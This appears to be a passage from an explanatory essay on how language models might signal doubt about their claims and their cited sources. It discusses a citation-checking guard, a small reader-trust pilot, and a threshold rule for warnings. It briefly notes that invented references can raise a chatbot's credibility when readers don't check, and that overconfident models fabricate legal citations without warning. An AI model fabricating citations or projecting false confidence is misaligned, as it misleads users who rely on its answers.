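The guard checks only whether a sentence is supported, so a sentence it flags may still be true. On 843 questions about whether a medical study's conclusion was yes or no, the guard's scores had almost no relation to the right answer, as the researchers intended.

### How readers respond to citations and doubts

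Displaying a citation can raise readers' trust in an answer even if the source is irrelevant, but readers who open a source and find that it doesn't match report sharply lower trust. Sohn, Hong and Park report these findings in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, where they summarise earlier research, including *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* by Ding and colleagues (2025). An invented or irrelevant reference can therefore benefit a chatbot's reputation as long as few people check.

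Sohn and colleagues ran a pilot to test whether a chatbot's expressions of doubt lead people to check its answers. Six participants answered obscure trivia questions with help from a chatbot. Half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Some answers began with "I'm not sure", and some linked to a working page on an unrelated topic. Participants could click a button to view the source, but could not search elsewhere.

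They opened the source 70% of the time when the chatbot expressed doubt and 30% of the time when it didn't. After opening it, they accepted 58% of the answers with a matching source and 16% of those with an unrelated one.

The pilot had too few participants to establish any of this, and its figures are hard to reconcile. Across all trials, participants accepted 60% of answers with matching sources and 55% of those with unrelated sources. If these percentages pool all the trials, participants who had not opened the source must have accepted about 62% of answers with matching sources and 99% of those with unrelated ones. Such a large difference is implausible, because they had little way of telling whether a source matched without opening it.

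Sohn and colleagues also conclude that expressing doubt reduced acceptance more when the source was unrelated. The drop was 10 points for unrelated sources and 6.6 for matching ones, a difference of two answers with 60 trials in each condition.

Rejecting an answer because its source is unrelated isn't necessarily good judgment either. The researchers balanced right and wrong answers but don't report how many of each participants accepted. If the balance held for both kinds of source, an unrelated link was no evidence that the answer was wrong. Participants who read "I'm not sure" couldn't know whether to doubt the answer or the link, so we can't tell from the pilot how they would have treated "I am confident of this but cannot name a reliable source".

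### When to state both

An answer with 20 cited sentences would contain 40 statements of confidence if the model stated both uncertainties for each one. Readers would probably start to skip them, and might miss the one that matters. Hedging can also lower an answer's credibility, though Sohn and colleagues note that in some contexts it makes an answer seem objective and careful.

A model can set a minimum for its confidence in a claim and another for its confidence in the source, then mention whichever falls short. If both minimums are 80%, a model with 95% confidence in the claim and 85% in the source would add nothing, while one with 40% in both would express doubt about both. With 90% for the claim and 30% for the source, it would state the claim and say that it had no reliable source. This works better than stating the two confidences only when they differ, which would add an unnecessary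 comment in the first case and omit a needed warning in the second.

The model can leave the remaining numbers out of the text and provide them on request. For the side effects of a model's advice or actions, OpenAI's 2025 Spec recommends summarising the key points first and providing a detailed record if asked, so as not to overwhelm the user. The same approach would suit confidence levels.

Under this rule, though, a sentence without a warning implies that both confidences are high. A model as overconfident as those in Alrajeh's test of legal citations would not warn readers about most of its fabrications. Printing every confidence number would not help, because those would be high too. The source confidence would need to come from a database search or a check like the guard, not from asking the model how sure it is.

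Selective warnings suit everyday questions, where readers rarely open the sources and one clear warning may get their attention. They are less useful in a court filing, because a lawyer has to open every cited case anyway and would get more use from a complete list of citations, with the least certain first.
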